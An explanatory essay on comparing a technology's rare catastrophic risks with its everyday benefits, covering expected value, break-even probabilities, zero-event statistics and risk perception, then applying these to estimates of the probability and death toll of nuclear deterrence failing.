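# Weighing a Technology's Rare Catastrophes Against Its Everyday Effects

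## How a rare catastrophe is compared with everyday effects

Some technologies do a moderate amount of good every day but carry a small chance of causing enormous harm. A nuclear power station supplies electricity for decades but might have a severe accident. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses helps to make vaccines but might let a virus escape. The everyday effects, meaning the benefits and harms of ordinary operation, can be counted from statistics, but the catastrophe mostly has to be estimated because it hasn't happened. Judging the technology as a whole means comparing the two, usually by calculating expected value, which began in the mathematics of gambling.

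### Expected value and the unlikely disaster

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability: EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the value of outcome i and pᵢ its probability. A ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning $500 has an expected value of $5. The idea grew out of letters between Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat about games of chance in the mid-1600s, and for a time mathematicians thought it fully described rational choice.

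The St Petersburg lottery challenged that view. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay more than a few dollars to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed replacing money with utility, which would rise more slowly than money does. The sum then becomes expected utility, EU = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ). Preferring $50 for certain to a coin toss for $100 is consistent with expected utility, because the second $50 may matter less to someone than the first.

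Under both versions, the most likely outcome can be a poor guide to what to do. The philosopher John Broome, in *A Small Chance of Disaster* (2013), illustrates this with a fire extinguisher. A house probably won't catch fire, but a fire would be so bad that the loss, multiplied by its small probability, can exceed the price of the extinguisher. Broome complains that climate scientists had mostly reported likely outcomes, although more than half of the published probability distributions gave a greater than 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 6.7°C. He sympathises with them because the middle of a distribution is easier to estimate from data than its edges, but a decision may depend on the edges.

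Broome doesn't think the worst case always outweighs the likely effects, and he compares expected deaths to check. According to the World Health Organization figures he cites, the likely sort of climate change will kill tens of millions of people. A climate catastrophe might kill billions. If its probability is 1 in 100, the expected deaths are billions divided by 100, or tens of millions. The two totals are about equal, so the catastrophe doesn't dominate the comparison through the deaths it would cause.

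A rare catastrophe might also dominate the comparison because of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. On what Broome calls a very conservative estimate, extinction within the next few thousand years would prevent the existence of tens of trillions of people. Whether that is a loss at all is a moral question that no measurement can settle, and the answer can change the size of the catastrophe by a factor of thousands. Many people feel that adding a happy person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself, which Broome calls the intuition of neutrality. Anyone who holds this view and also thinks extinction is uniquely terrible needs to explain how the two fit together.

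Critics object to expected value, especially when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes enormous, as in the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. Broome himself grants that the theory's axioms are open to doubt and claims only that it is closer to the truth than its rivals, which seems a fair reason to start with it.

### Putting lives and money in the same units

Adding up a technology's rare and everyday effects requires a common unit. Deaths can be compared directly with deaths, but comparing deaths with cheaper electricity requires putting a monetary value on preventing a death. Governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments will pay for small reductions in risk, scaled up to one expected death avoided. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2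 million, and one fewer of them would die on average. The US Department of Transportation gives this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

Putting a money value on health effects is contested. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped doing so for the health benefits of its air-pollution rules while it looked for other methods. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that the agency said the dollar figures had implied more certainty than was justified, and that critics accused it of setting the value of a life at zero. The article adds that the Clean Air Act doesn't require a cost-benefit comparison. Still, the critics have a point, because an effect without a money value is left out of a total in dollars, and a reader who looks only at the total will treat it as zero.

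The value of a statistical life is also hard to apply to catastrophes, because it comes from what people pay to avoid small risks. At $14.2 million per life, 4 billion deaths would be valued at about $57 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's annual economic output. Nobody could pay that, and no one has observed people making choices at that scale. When the everyday benefit is also mostly lives saved, it is safer to compare lives directly than to convert them to money.

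### The break-even probability

Take a technology with an everyday net benefit of b a year and a catastrophe that would cost L, in the same units. If the chance of the catastrophe in any year is p, the expected value of running the technology for a year is b − pL. This is positive when p is small and negative when p is large, and it crosses zero at

p\* = b / L

which is the break-even probability. (If the technology yields no benefit in the year of the catastrophe, the exact answer is b / (b + L). When L is thousands of times larger than b, the difference is negligible.)

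Suppose a hypothetical technology saves 100,000 lives a year, and its catastrophe would kill 4 billion people. Then p\* is 100,000 divided by 4,000,000,000, or 1 in 40,000 a year. If the actual risk is 1 in 400,000 a year, the technology causes 10,000 expected deaths a year, a tenth of the number of lives it saves. If the risk is 1 in 4,000, it causes a million expected deaths a year, ten times the number it saves. In either case, someone who observed the technology for a decade would almost certainly see a million lives saved and no catastrophe.

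The break-even probability depends on the moral judgements that go into L. If the catastrophe were extinction and L included 40 trillion lost future lives, p\* would fall to 1 in 400 million. Using expected utility can also change p\*. Suppose utility follows the logarithm of the number of people alive, starting from 8 billion, so that each further death counts for more as fewer people remain. Killing half of humanity then counts as somewhat worse than 4 billion separate deaths, and p\* drops from 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 55,000. For a catastrophe that left only 100 million survivors, it drops from 1 in 79,000 to about 1 in 350,000. For extinction, the logarithm runs to minus infinity, so no benefit would justify any risk, however small. Broome objects to this kind of unbounded badness, which he finds in the economist Martin Weitzman's work on climate catastrophe, because, he argues, a finite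 species on a finite planet can only lose a finite amount.

So far the comparison has been with a world that lacks the technology but is otherwise the same and perfectly safe. Real choices are rarely like that. A technology should be compared with the options actually available, and anything that would happen under all of them cancels out. Suppose the alternative to the invented technology is a substitute that saves 80,000 lives a year and carries a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of the same catastrophe. The original then saves only 20,000 more lives a year, which justifies an extra risk of at most 20,000 in 4 billion, or 1 in 200,000, on top of the substitute's 1 in 100,000. The highest acceptable risk is therefore about 1 in 67,000 a year, stricter than before because the substitute provides most of the benefit. If the alternative instead saved nobody and carried a 1 in 50,000 risk of its own,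 the limit would loosen to about 1 in 22,000.

Rare benefits should be counted in the same way as rare harms. If the invented technology also had a 1 in 80,000 chance each year of preventing an unrelated disaster that would have killed 4 billion people, that would be worth 50,000 expected lives a year. This would raise the total benefit to 150,000 lives a year and the break-even probability to about 1 in 27,000. An analyst who counts a remote harm but dismisses an equally remote benefit as speculation, or does the reverse, has decided the answer in advance. Nuclear deterrence is the leading example, since its defenders credit it with preventing great wars and its critics expect it to lead to one.

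### What "important" can mean

People who argue over whether a technology is important are often answering different questions. One question is what the technology has done so far. The hypothetical technology has saved 5 million lives in its first fifty years, and no estimate of its future risk changes that.

A technology can also be judged by its expected effect. Suppose it saves 100,000 lives a year but carries a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of a catastrophe that would kill 4 billion people. That risk amounts to 400,000 expected deaths a year, so the technology has an expected net loss of 300,000 lives. By this measure, its most important effect comes from an event that has never occurred. A historian who looks at what has happened and a risk analyst who looks at expected deaths could therefore agree on every number and still rank the technology differently.

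A minister or a donor usually needs to know how much a decision about the technology can change. A safety measure that halved the 1 in 10,000 risk would save an expected 200,000 lives a year, twice the technology's whole everyday benefit, even though nobody could identify a person it had saved. But a technology can have a large expected effect while a particular decision-maker has almost no influence over it. Suppose ten countries each run a tenth of the technology, with a tenth of the risk. If one country gives it up, it forgoes 10,000 lives saved a year and removes 40,000 expected deaths, but if its neighbours expand to fill the gap, neither total changes.

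### How much an accident-free record can prove

One could argue that the risk must be small because the technology has run for decades without a catastrophe. Statisticians use a calculation called the rule of three to estimate how small.

If the chance of the event is p in each trial, the chance of avoiding it once is 1 − p, and the chance of avoiding it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record:

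(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so after n trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on the probability per trial is about 3/n. The approximation is decent even for short records. At 20 trials it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths from new keyhole operations. They calculated upper bounds on the risk from published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. These results were compatible with a risk of up to 4 in 1,000 operations in the series with the lowest bound, and up to 120 in 1,000 in the series with the highest.

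Surgeons can gather more evidence by doing more operations, but evidence about the invented technology accumulates only as years pass. Excluding a risk above its break-even probability at 95% confidence requires 3/n to fall to 1/40,000, which takes 120,000 accident-free years, more than twenty times as long as people have been writing. An accident-free record of 80 years gives an upper bound of 3.75% a year, some 1,500 times the break-even level. The record also does little to distinguish a good technology from a terrible one. With a yearly risk of 1 in 4,000, ten times the break-even level, the chance of 80 accident-free years is still 98%.

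Spreading the technology over many sites doesn't shorten the wait. A thousand plants produce a thousand plant-years of experience every year, but if any one of them could set off the global catastrophe, each is allowed only a thousandth of the permitted risk. The two factors cancel, so the wait is still 120,000 years.

Even this assumes that the trials are independent and the rate is constant, and years of operation satisfy neither assumption very well. A war or a financial crisis can raise the risk at every site at once. Operators lower the rate when they learn from near misses and raise it when they cut corners after long quiet spells. If the machines, the staff and the politics have all changed since the first decade, that decade is weak evidence about the coming one. Most of these complications make an accident-free record weaker evidence of safety than its length suggests, although a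 technology that has clearly become safer may deserve a lower risk estimate than its whole history implies.

But treating the upper bound as the risk would be a mistake. A bound of 3.75% a year would mean 150 million expected deaths a year from the invented technology, and by that reasoning every new device with an imaginable catastrophe would fail simply because it was new. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give an example of the error this can cause in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate, which the rule of three puts at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that cautious bound as the rate would have put her chance of being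 ill at 1.8%, while the best estimate of the rate put it at 5.3%, so caution about the test would have led to underestimating the risk to the child.

Their alternative is a Bayesian method that starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown rate based on everything known beforehand, then updates it on the clean record and takes the average of the result. The average is the right quantity for an expected-value sum because expected loss is L times the average of p. But with no events in the data, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and Winkler and colleagues found that even the priors statisticians recommend as neutral give different estimates.

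The same is true of the invented technology. After 80 years without a catastrophe, one standard neutral prior (every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely) gives an average risk of about 1.2% a year, and another, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that. Both estimates are hundreds of times above break-even, and both priors are unreasonable starting points, since each puts half its weight on rates above 50% a year. If engineers had instead studied the mechanism and estimated the risk at 1 in 4,000 a year, with as much confidence as 4,000 years of data would justify, the 80 years would move their estimate only to 1 in 4,080. Nearly all the information comes from studying how the catastrophe could happen, and if that study is wrong, the record will not reveal the error in time.

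### Learning the odds by living with them

Most people never see such a study. They form their view of a technology by using it, and psychologists have found that people who learn from experience treat rare events differently from people who read about the odds.

The standard experiment comes from Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They had 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choose from pairs of gambles that paid real money, at 2 US cents a point. Each student faced three of the six pairs. Half the students read a description of the gambles, such as an 80% chance of 4 points, otherwise nothing, against 3 points for sure. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press showed one outcome drawn from that button's gamble. Pressing was free, and they could press as often as they liked before choosing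 which gamble to play for money. The table gives the share of each group that chose the option with the higher expected value.

| Option with higher expected value | Other option | Read the odds | Sampled the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
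| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. The direction of the difference was always consistent with people who read the odds choosing as if rare events were more likely than they were, and people who sampled choosing as if they were less likely. The third row, which comes closest to the problem of a dangerous technology, offers a choice between a small certain loss and a 10% chance of a loss more than ten times as large. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of those who read the odds and 28% of those who sampled.

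Much of this was due to chance in what the students sampled. They typically stopped after about 15 presses across both buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its true probability would predict. That is normal for small samples. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% event, they will see the event twice on average, but 392 of them will see it once or never and only 323 will see it more than twice. In the third problem, all 12 students who saw the big loss less often than expected went on to take the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it as often as expected or more. Students also gave more weight to recent draws, which seldom include a rare event. The outcomes in the second half of a student's sampling predicted 75% of final choices, while those in the first half predicted only 59%.

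The original experiment had only 100 students, but the effect has held up, with limits. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. On the simplest measure, the average gap was 9.7 percentage points, much smaller than the original 36. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and it widened in those choices as the rare event became rarer. Between two risky options it almost vanished on that measure, though another measure still showed a reduced gap. The typical sample was 20 draws, and in 36% of cases at least one possible outcome never appeared. Unrepresentative samples don't fully explain the gap, however. When Wulff and colleagues looked only at cases where people's experience closely matched the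 true odds, a gap remained in five of the six problems that had enough data to check.

Applying these results to technologies takes some care, because the gambles were for cents and the rarest event in the 2004 experiment had a probability of 2.5%, a thousand times the break-even risk of 1 in 40,000. The gap is also large when people compare a risky option with a safe one but small when both options are risky, so its size for a technology depends on how people picture the alternative. But the sampling problem can only get worse as events get rarer. Someone who lives for 80 years alongside a technology at ten times its break-even risk has a 98% chance of never experiencing the catastrophe. A printed estimate can supply the information that experience leaves out, although people who read printed odds have the opposite bias.

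## How likely nuclear deterrence is to fail, and at what cost

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat only works if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to carry it out, so during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each spread theirs across land-based missiles, submarines and long-range bombers. According to *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021), neither side could expect to destroy all three at once, so neither had much reason to strike first. But both also wanted to be able to launch before incoming missiles landed, which can leave a leader only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. In *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye calls this sort of tension a usability paradox, because weapons must be usable enough to deter an attack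 but not so easy to use that they might bring about a nuclear war.

Defenders of deterrence count the wars it prevents as its everyday benefit. Weighing the risk of nuclear war against that benefit requires estimating how likely one is each year and how many people it would kill. Analysts' estimates of each vary by a factor of ten or more.

### What the accident-free record can rule out

Counting past events is the simplest way to estimate a probability, but *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) explains why nobody should rely on it for nuclear war. The paper's count of one nuclear war in the 72 years since 1945 gives a rate of 1.4% a year. But in 1945 only one country had the bomb, and it could attack without fearing retaliation. The risk also rises and falls with politics, and several incidents since 1945 might have ended in war if they had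 gone slightly differently.

It makes more sense to count from 1949, when a second country acquired the bomb. That gives 77 years of two-sided deterrence without a nuclear attack, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the annual risk is 3/77, or just under 4%. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, starts around 1960 instead because he considers earlier arsenals too small for deterrence in the modern sense. His starting date raises the bound to about 4.5%.

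A small yearly risk of nuclear war adds up over time. If war has a constant yearly rate r, the chance of at least one war in t years is 1 − e^(−rt), which for small rates is almost the same as compounding the yearly probability. The table shows the future chance of war at several constant rates, and how likely the 77 years without nuclear war would have been at each.

| Risk per year | War within 10 years | War within 100 years | 77 years without war |
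|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| 0.25% | 2% | 22% | 82% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 46% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 21% |
| 3.8% | 32% | 98% | 5% |

If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, a war would be more likely than not within a century, but there would still have been close to an even chance of having none so far. The lack of a war lets us reject the views of the most extreme pessimists, such as the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow, who in 1960 called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", but we can't use it to decide between a careful pessimist and an optimist. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, used Bayes's theorem to assess three routes to war (a crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates) and put the expected probability of a nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50%. That is just over 1% a year, so the absence of a war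 does little to refute it.

Some people think the record is even weaker evidence, because only survivors can examine it. If there had been a large enough nuclear war, most of the people now studying its probability would not be here to study it. Philosophers call this effect an anthropic shadow. Baum and colleagues accept a version of the argument, taken from work by the astronomer Milan Ćirković and his co-authors, and conclude that the risk is probably higher than one would estimate by counting past wars.

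The chance of 77 years without nuclear war is 93% if the yearly risk is 0.1% and 46% if it is 1%, so on an ordinary reading the peace favours the lower risk by two to one. But if any nuclear war would have killed everybody, anyone alive to check would find a record of peace whether the risk was high or low. If we take our own existence as given and ask only what an existing observer should expect to see, the peace no longer favours the lower risk.

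The obvious reply is that we shouldn't take our existence for granted. Someone who is forced to play Russian roulette with a revolver that holds either one bullet or five, and who survives, should now think that one bullet is more likely. They could never have observed the other outcome, but they were much more likely to survive with one bullet than with five, and they have learned that they survived. People born before 1949 are in much the same position with respect to nuclear war. For people born later, the answer depends on whether one's own birth counts as evidence in the way that one's own survival does, which is much harder to settle.

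This dispute matters less for nuclear war than for a catastrophe that would leave no survivors. If a war would have halved the number of people alive now to look back on the period, the peaceful record still favours the lower risk, even under the reasoning that produces the shadow, but by about 1.5 to one instead of two to one. The record was already weak evidence, and the shadow makes it only somewhat weaker.

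Nye also objects to the arithmetic's assumption that each year is like a separate coin toss. He thinks human affairs are closer to loaded dice, where one throw changes the odds on the next. The risk was lower in 1963 because it had been so high in 1962, when the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments. He quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, a designer of the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1% this year, and each year we cut it to 80% of what it was the year before, the yearly risks for all time add up to 1% / (1 − 0.8), or 5%.

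Nye is right that a constant risk is an assumption and that eventual war isn't mathematically certain. But Garwin's example requires the risk to fall below 0.1% within about eleven years and below 0.01% within about twenty-one, and then to keep falling through every change of leader and every new weapon. Dangerous events can also cluster, as when one country's alert prompts another's. And a varying risk doesn't make the past look much safer, because the absence of nuclear war so far limits roughly the sum of the yearly risks. If the risk in 1962 was one in three and every other year was safe, the average over 77 years would still be 0.4% a year.

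### Near misses and chains of failure

Nuclear wars are too rare to count, but researchers can count the incidents that might have led to them. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 Soviet warning systems showed five American missiles approaching, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a false alarm and didn't report them. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a rocket studying the northern lights for a submarine-launched missile, and Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to retaliate.

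Experts disagree about how close these incidents came to nuclear war. Other accounts of the submarine incident hold that Savitsky was never close to firing. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents, perhaps the largest collection of its kind, but declined to say how close any of them came because of this disagreement. They contrast Lewis and colleagues, who argued in 2014 that many incidents came quite close, with Tertrais, who argued in 2017 that none had since 1945.

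Counting close calls doesn't settle how likely deterrence is to fail. Bennett, a political scientist who wrote the chapter on historical cases in Scouras's book, lists thirteen incidents in which a weapon might have detonated by accident or without authority. No weapon detonated in any of them. If each incident had the same chance of ending in a detonation, this record rules out a chance above about 21% per incident at 95% confidence, but both 1% and 15% remain possible. The list can be read as evidence that safeguards work or that the system keeps producing emergencies. Governments have also presumably kept some incidents secret.

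Near misses are more useful in a model that splits the events leading to war into steps, since some of the steps have happened often enough to measure. In 2008 Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, built such a model only for wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba.

1. He counted three events in 50 years that could have set off such a crisis: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, Ronald Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the later plan for American missile defences in Eastern Europe. That is 6% a year.
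2. One of the three produced a crisis, so he multiplied by a third, which gives 2% a year.
3. For the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, he had only the recollections of those involved. He chose a range of 10% to 50%.
4. For the chance that one use grows into full-scale war, he again took 10% to 50%.

Multiplying the estimates for the first three steps gives a 0.2% to 1% yearly chance of nuclear use, and including the fourth gives a 0.02% to 0.5% yearly chance of full-scale war. Hellman regards these as lower bounds because he left out every crisis that doesn't involve Cuba.

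Hellman's argument depends mostly on the third step. John F. Kennedy later told an aide that he had put the chance of the Soviets going to war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at up to one in a hundred. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because neither man had known about the nuclear torpedoes, or about the battlefield nuclear weapons the Soviets had placed on Cuba to repel an invasion. That seems reasonable, but it is still a judgement about a single fortnight in 1962. Replacing Hellman's range with Bundy's figure lowers the estimated yearly risk of nuclear use to 0.02%. The first two steps are uncertain too. Baum and colleagues point out that with slightly different luck Hellman might have counted one initiating event, or five, and they would have given those steps a range as well.

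*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) examines a different route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires what it believes is a counterattack. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the failures that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the failures' probabilities where several must coincide, and adds their rates where any one would be enough.

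They modelled the American warning system and assumed that the Russian one works similarly. An alarm from one type of sensor leads to a first conference of operators, confirmation from a second type leads to a threat assessment, and a convincing threat assessment leads to a third conference that includes the president. From 1977 to 1983, the American system had 43 to 255 first-stage alarms a year, 999 in all. Their figures imply that six alarms reached the second stage in those seven years. In calm times, an alarm must pass the second stage before it reaches the president. In a crisis, they assumed, one first-stage alarm that nobody could explain in time might be enough.

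They then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from a range. In a preprint of the paper, the average result is a 2% chance per year of a launch on a false alarm. The median is 0.9%, and the middle 90% of results run from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%. The averages are well above the medians because some runs gave much higher probabilities than the rest.

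A 2% yearly risk from false alarms alone is very high, partly because of how the model treats events that have never happened. Barrett and colleagues started with every value equally likely for the chance that a second-stage alarm goes on to the president, and for the chance that leaders then launch. This is the same neutral prior that made the invented technology look far too dangerous. After ten alarms that went no further, it still gives the eleventh a 1 in 12 chance of going further. The prior also meant that when they lowered the assumed number of false alarms, the risk fell by less than one would expect, because fewer alarms provided less evidence that operators catch them. Barrett and colleagues accept that some of their inputs are probably too high, but they also left out many ways the system could fail, and they advise readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any single value.

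The trends seem more reliable than the totals. Moving both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders longer to check a warning, cut the median risk from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Nuclear terrorism contributed little to the risk of a mistaken launch compared with ordinary false alarms.

Baum and colleagues tried to cover every route to nuclear war in one model. Its 14 scenarios fall into two groups. In one, a state that knows it isn't under nuclear attack decides to strike first, and in the other, a state wrongly believes a nuclear attack has begun. The total rate of nuclear war is the rate of provocations times the chance that one leads to a first strike, plus the rate of false beliefs times the chance that one leads to a launch. They chose not to put numbers in the model because they thought any estimate would involve considerable guesswork and would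 probably be quite wrong.

### Asking people to forecast

Several groups have collected experts' guesses about how likely nuclear deterrence is to fail. The largest survey of nuclear experts is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* by Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) for the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The typical participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

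The median expert put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. A sample of the American public gave a median of 10%. Spread over the roughly 21 years to 2045, the experts' figure comes to about 0.25% a year and the superforecasters' to about 0.05%. Participants thought the rivalry between Russia and NATO was the most likely source of such a catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly over the rivalries between China and the United States, on the Korean Peninsula, between India and Pakistan, and between Israel and Iran. Most participants lived in the United States, Western Europe or South Asia, and very few lived in East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

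Earlier surveys asked about other events, and the estimates depend heavily on how the event is defined. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 security specialists how likely a nuclear attack of any kind was within ten years, and the median answer was 20%. No attack occurred, but a 20% forecast implies an 80% chance of that outcome. A 2022 tournament asked about a much more severe event, a nuclear war that would cut the world's population by at least a tenth. The median domain expert gave it an 8% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster 4%. Neither group seems to expect the risk to decline steadily, as it does in Garwin's example, because their forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply an almost constant yearly risk.

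| Source | Event | Approximate risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lundgren | Nuclear war during a past period of 66 years | Over 1% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | 2% average, 0.9% median |
| Hellman | Nuclear use after a crisis over Cuba | 0.2% to 1% |
| Hellman | Full-scale war after a crisis over Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths | 0.25% |
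| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% |
| 2022 tournament, experts | At least a tenth of humanity dies | 0.11% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | At least a tenth of humanity dies | 0.05% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events, from a single weapon used at sea to an all-out exchange, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. A launch on a false alarm between the two largest nuclear powers would very probably kill more than 10 million people, and Barrett and colleagues' average estimate for that route alone is about eight times the typical expert's estimate for all routes to a death toll that high. The 77-year record fits the experts' estimates better, but not by enough to show which is right.

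Individuals also disagree widely, which the medians do not show. Answers to the Lugar survey ranged from 0 to 100%, and only 18 of the 79 respondents gave an answer in the most common range, 1% to 9%. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent track records estimated the chance of being killed in London by a Russian nuclear weapon over the following month. Their highest estimate was 4 million times their lowest.

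The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes an attempt to find out why people disagree so much about the risk of nuclear escalation. In 2024 the researchers held workshops with 36 experts on US conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. Each participant read imaginary crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance of escalation from one threshold to the next: another 100 deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use, and so on up to the destruction of an all-out war. The participants mostly agreed that the first nuclear explosion would be a test or a demonstration. Their estimates differed widely, which the researchers attributed more to profound disagreement about how escalation works than to flaws in forecasting as a method.

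Governments act on such numbers anyway. The journalist Bob Woodward reports that in the autumn of 2022, American intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The estimate apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against it.

### How many people would die

The immediate effects of one weapon are fairly well understood. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* describes an 800-kiloton warhead, the most common size on Russian intercontinental missiles, exploding over New York. Almost everyone within 2.5 km would die from the blast or the radiation. Most houses within 6.5 km would collapse, and people in the open as far as 10 km away would suffer third-degree burns. As many as 2 million people could die. An explosion near the ground would also throw up radioactive dust,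 which could stay lethal in the local area for days or weeks. The number of deaths from this fallout would depend on the wind and on whether people found shelter.

A nuclear war's toll depends on how many weapons the combatants fire and how many hit cities. Nine countries held about 12,000 warheads in 2024, down from about 70,000 in 1986, and Russia and the United States owned most of them. The total was still falling, but only because a backlog of thousands of retired Cold War warheads was being dismantled. The number of usable warheads has grown since about 2017. China had about 500 in 2024, more than double its 2020 stock, and American defence analysts thought it might pass 1,000 by 2030. New START, the last treaty to limit the two largest arsenals, capped Russia and the United States at 1,550 deployed warheads each. It expired in February 2026 and had no provision for a further extension.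 A United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons has been in force since 2021, but none of the nine countries had signed it when it took effect.

The larger and more controversial part of the toll is famine. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would rise above the rain clouds, where it can stay for years, blocking sunlight and ruining harvests far from the fighting. The most widely cited estimates of the death toll come from a 2022 study in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues, who fed the results of climate models into models of crops and fisheries. In the smallest war they modeled, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each over cities. This kills 27 million people directly, and by the end of the second year 255 million have no food. In the largest, between Russia and the United States and their allies, 360 million die directly and more than 5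 billion go without food.

Those figures rest on some severe assumptions. In the study, international food trade stops altogether and farmers don't switch to hardier crops. The study also assumes that a given number of explosions will put a given mass of soot into the upper atmosphere, which the critics dispute.

A Los Alamos National Laboratory team led by Jon Reisner modelled the same 100-weapon war and found that it would cool the planet by 0 to 0.5°C, mostly near the poles. Robock and Brian Toon find that it would cool the planet by 1 to 2°C for 3 to 10 years. The estimates differ because of disagreement over how much soot a burning city would produce, how much of it would reach the stratosphere and how long it would stay there, which no one can test by experiment.

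There is also little independent work on the question. Robock or Toon contributed to six of nine papers that estimate the cooling. Critics suspect Robock and Toon of exaggerating because the two believe that fear of nuclear winter prevents war. One could equally suspect Reisner's team of bias, since the US defence and energy departments paid for its study. 80,000 Hours finds plausible criticisms on both sides and remains unsure. A 2025 report by the US National Academies, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, examined the steps from the choice of targets through fire, smoke and climate to food supplies. It found large gaps in knowledge and called for more research.

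Even the worst of these famines would leave billions alive. Scouras (2019) argues in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that nuclear war is not an existential risk, because he sees no credible scenario in which humans fail to survive and repopulate the earth. However, 80,000 Hours collected estimates of the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years that range from 0.005% to 1%, and its own guess is about 0.01%. If the loss of future generations counts, even risks this small can outweigh all the other deaths, as they did for the invented technology.

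### Multiplying two bad estimates

Scouras distrusts existing estimates of both the probability and the consequences of deterrence failing. Published estimates of the probability run from zero to certainty, and he considers them all questionable because they rest on either intuition or simple, perhaps simplistic, analysis. He thinks researchers can at best set a lower bound on the consequences. American research concentrated on blast and other effects that military planners needed to predict, and largely neglected fires, damage to electrical grids and the collapse of supply chains. He adds that the US Department of Defense leaves nuclear winter out of its planning.

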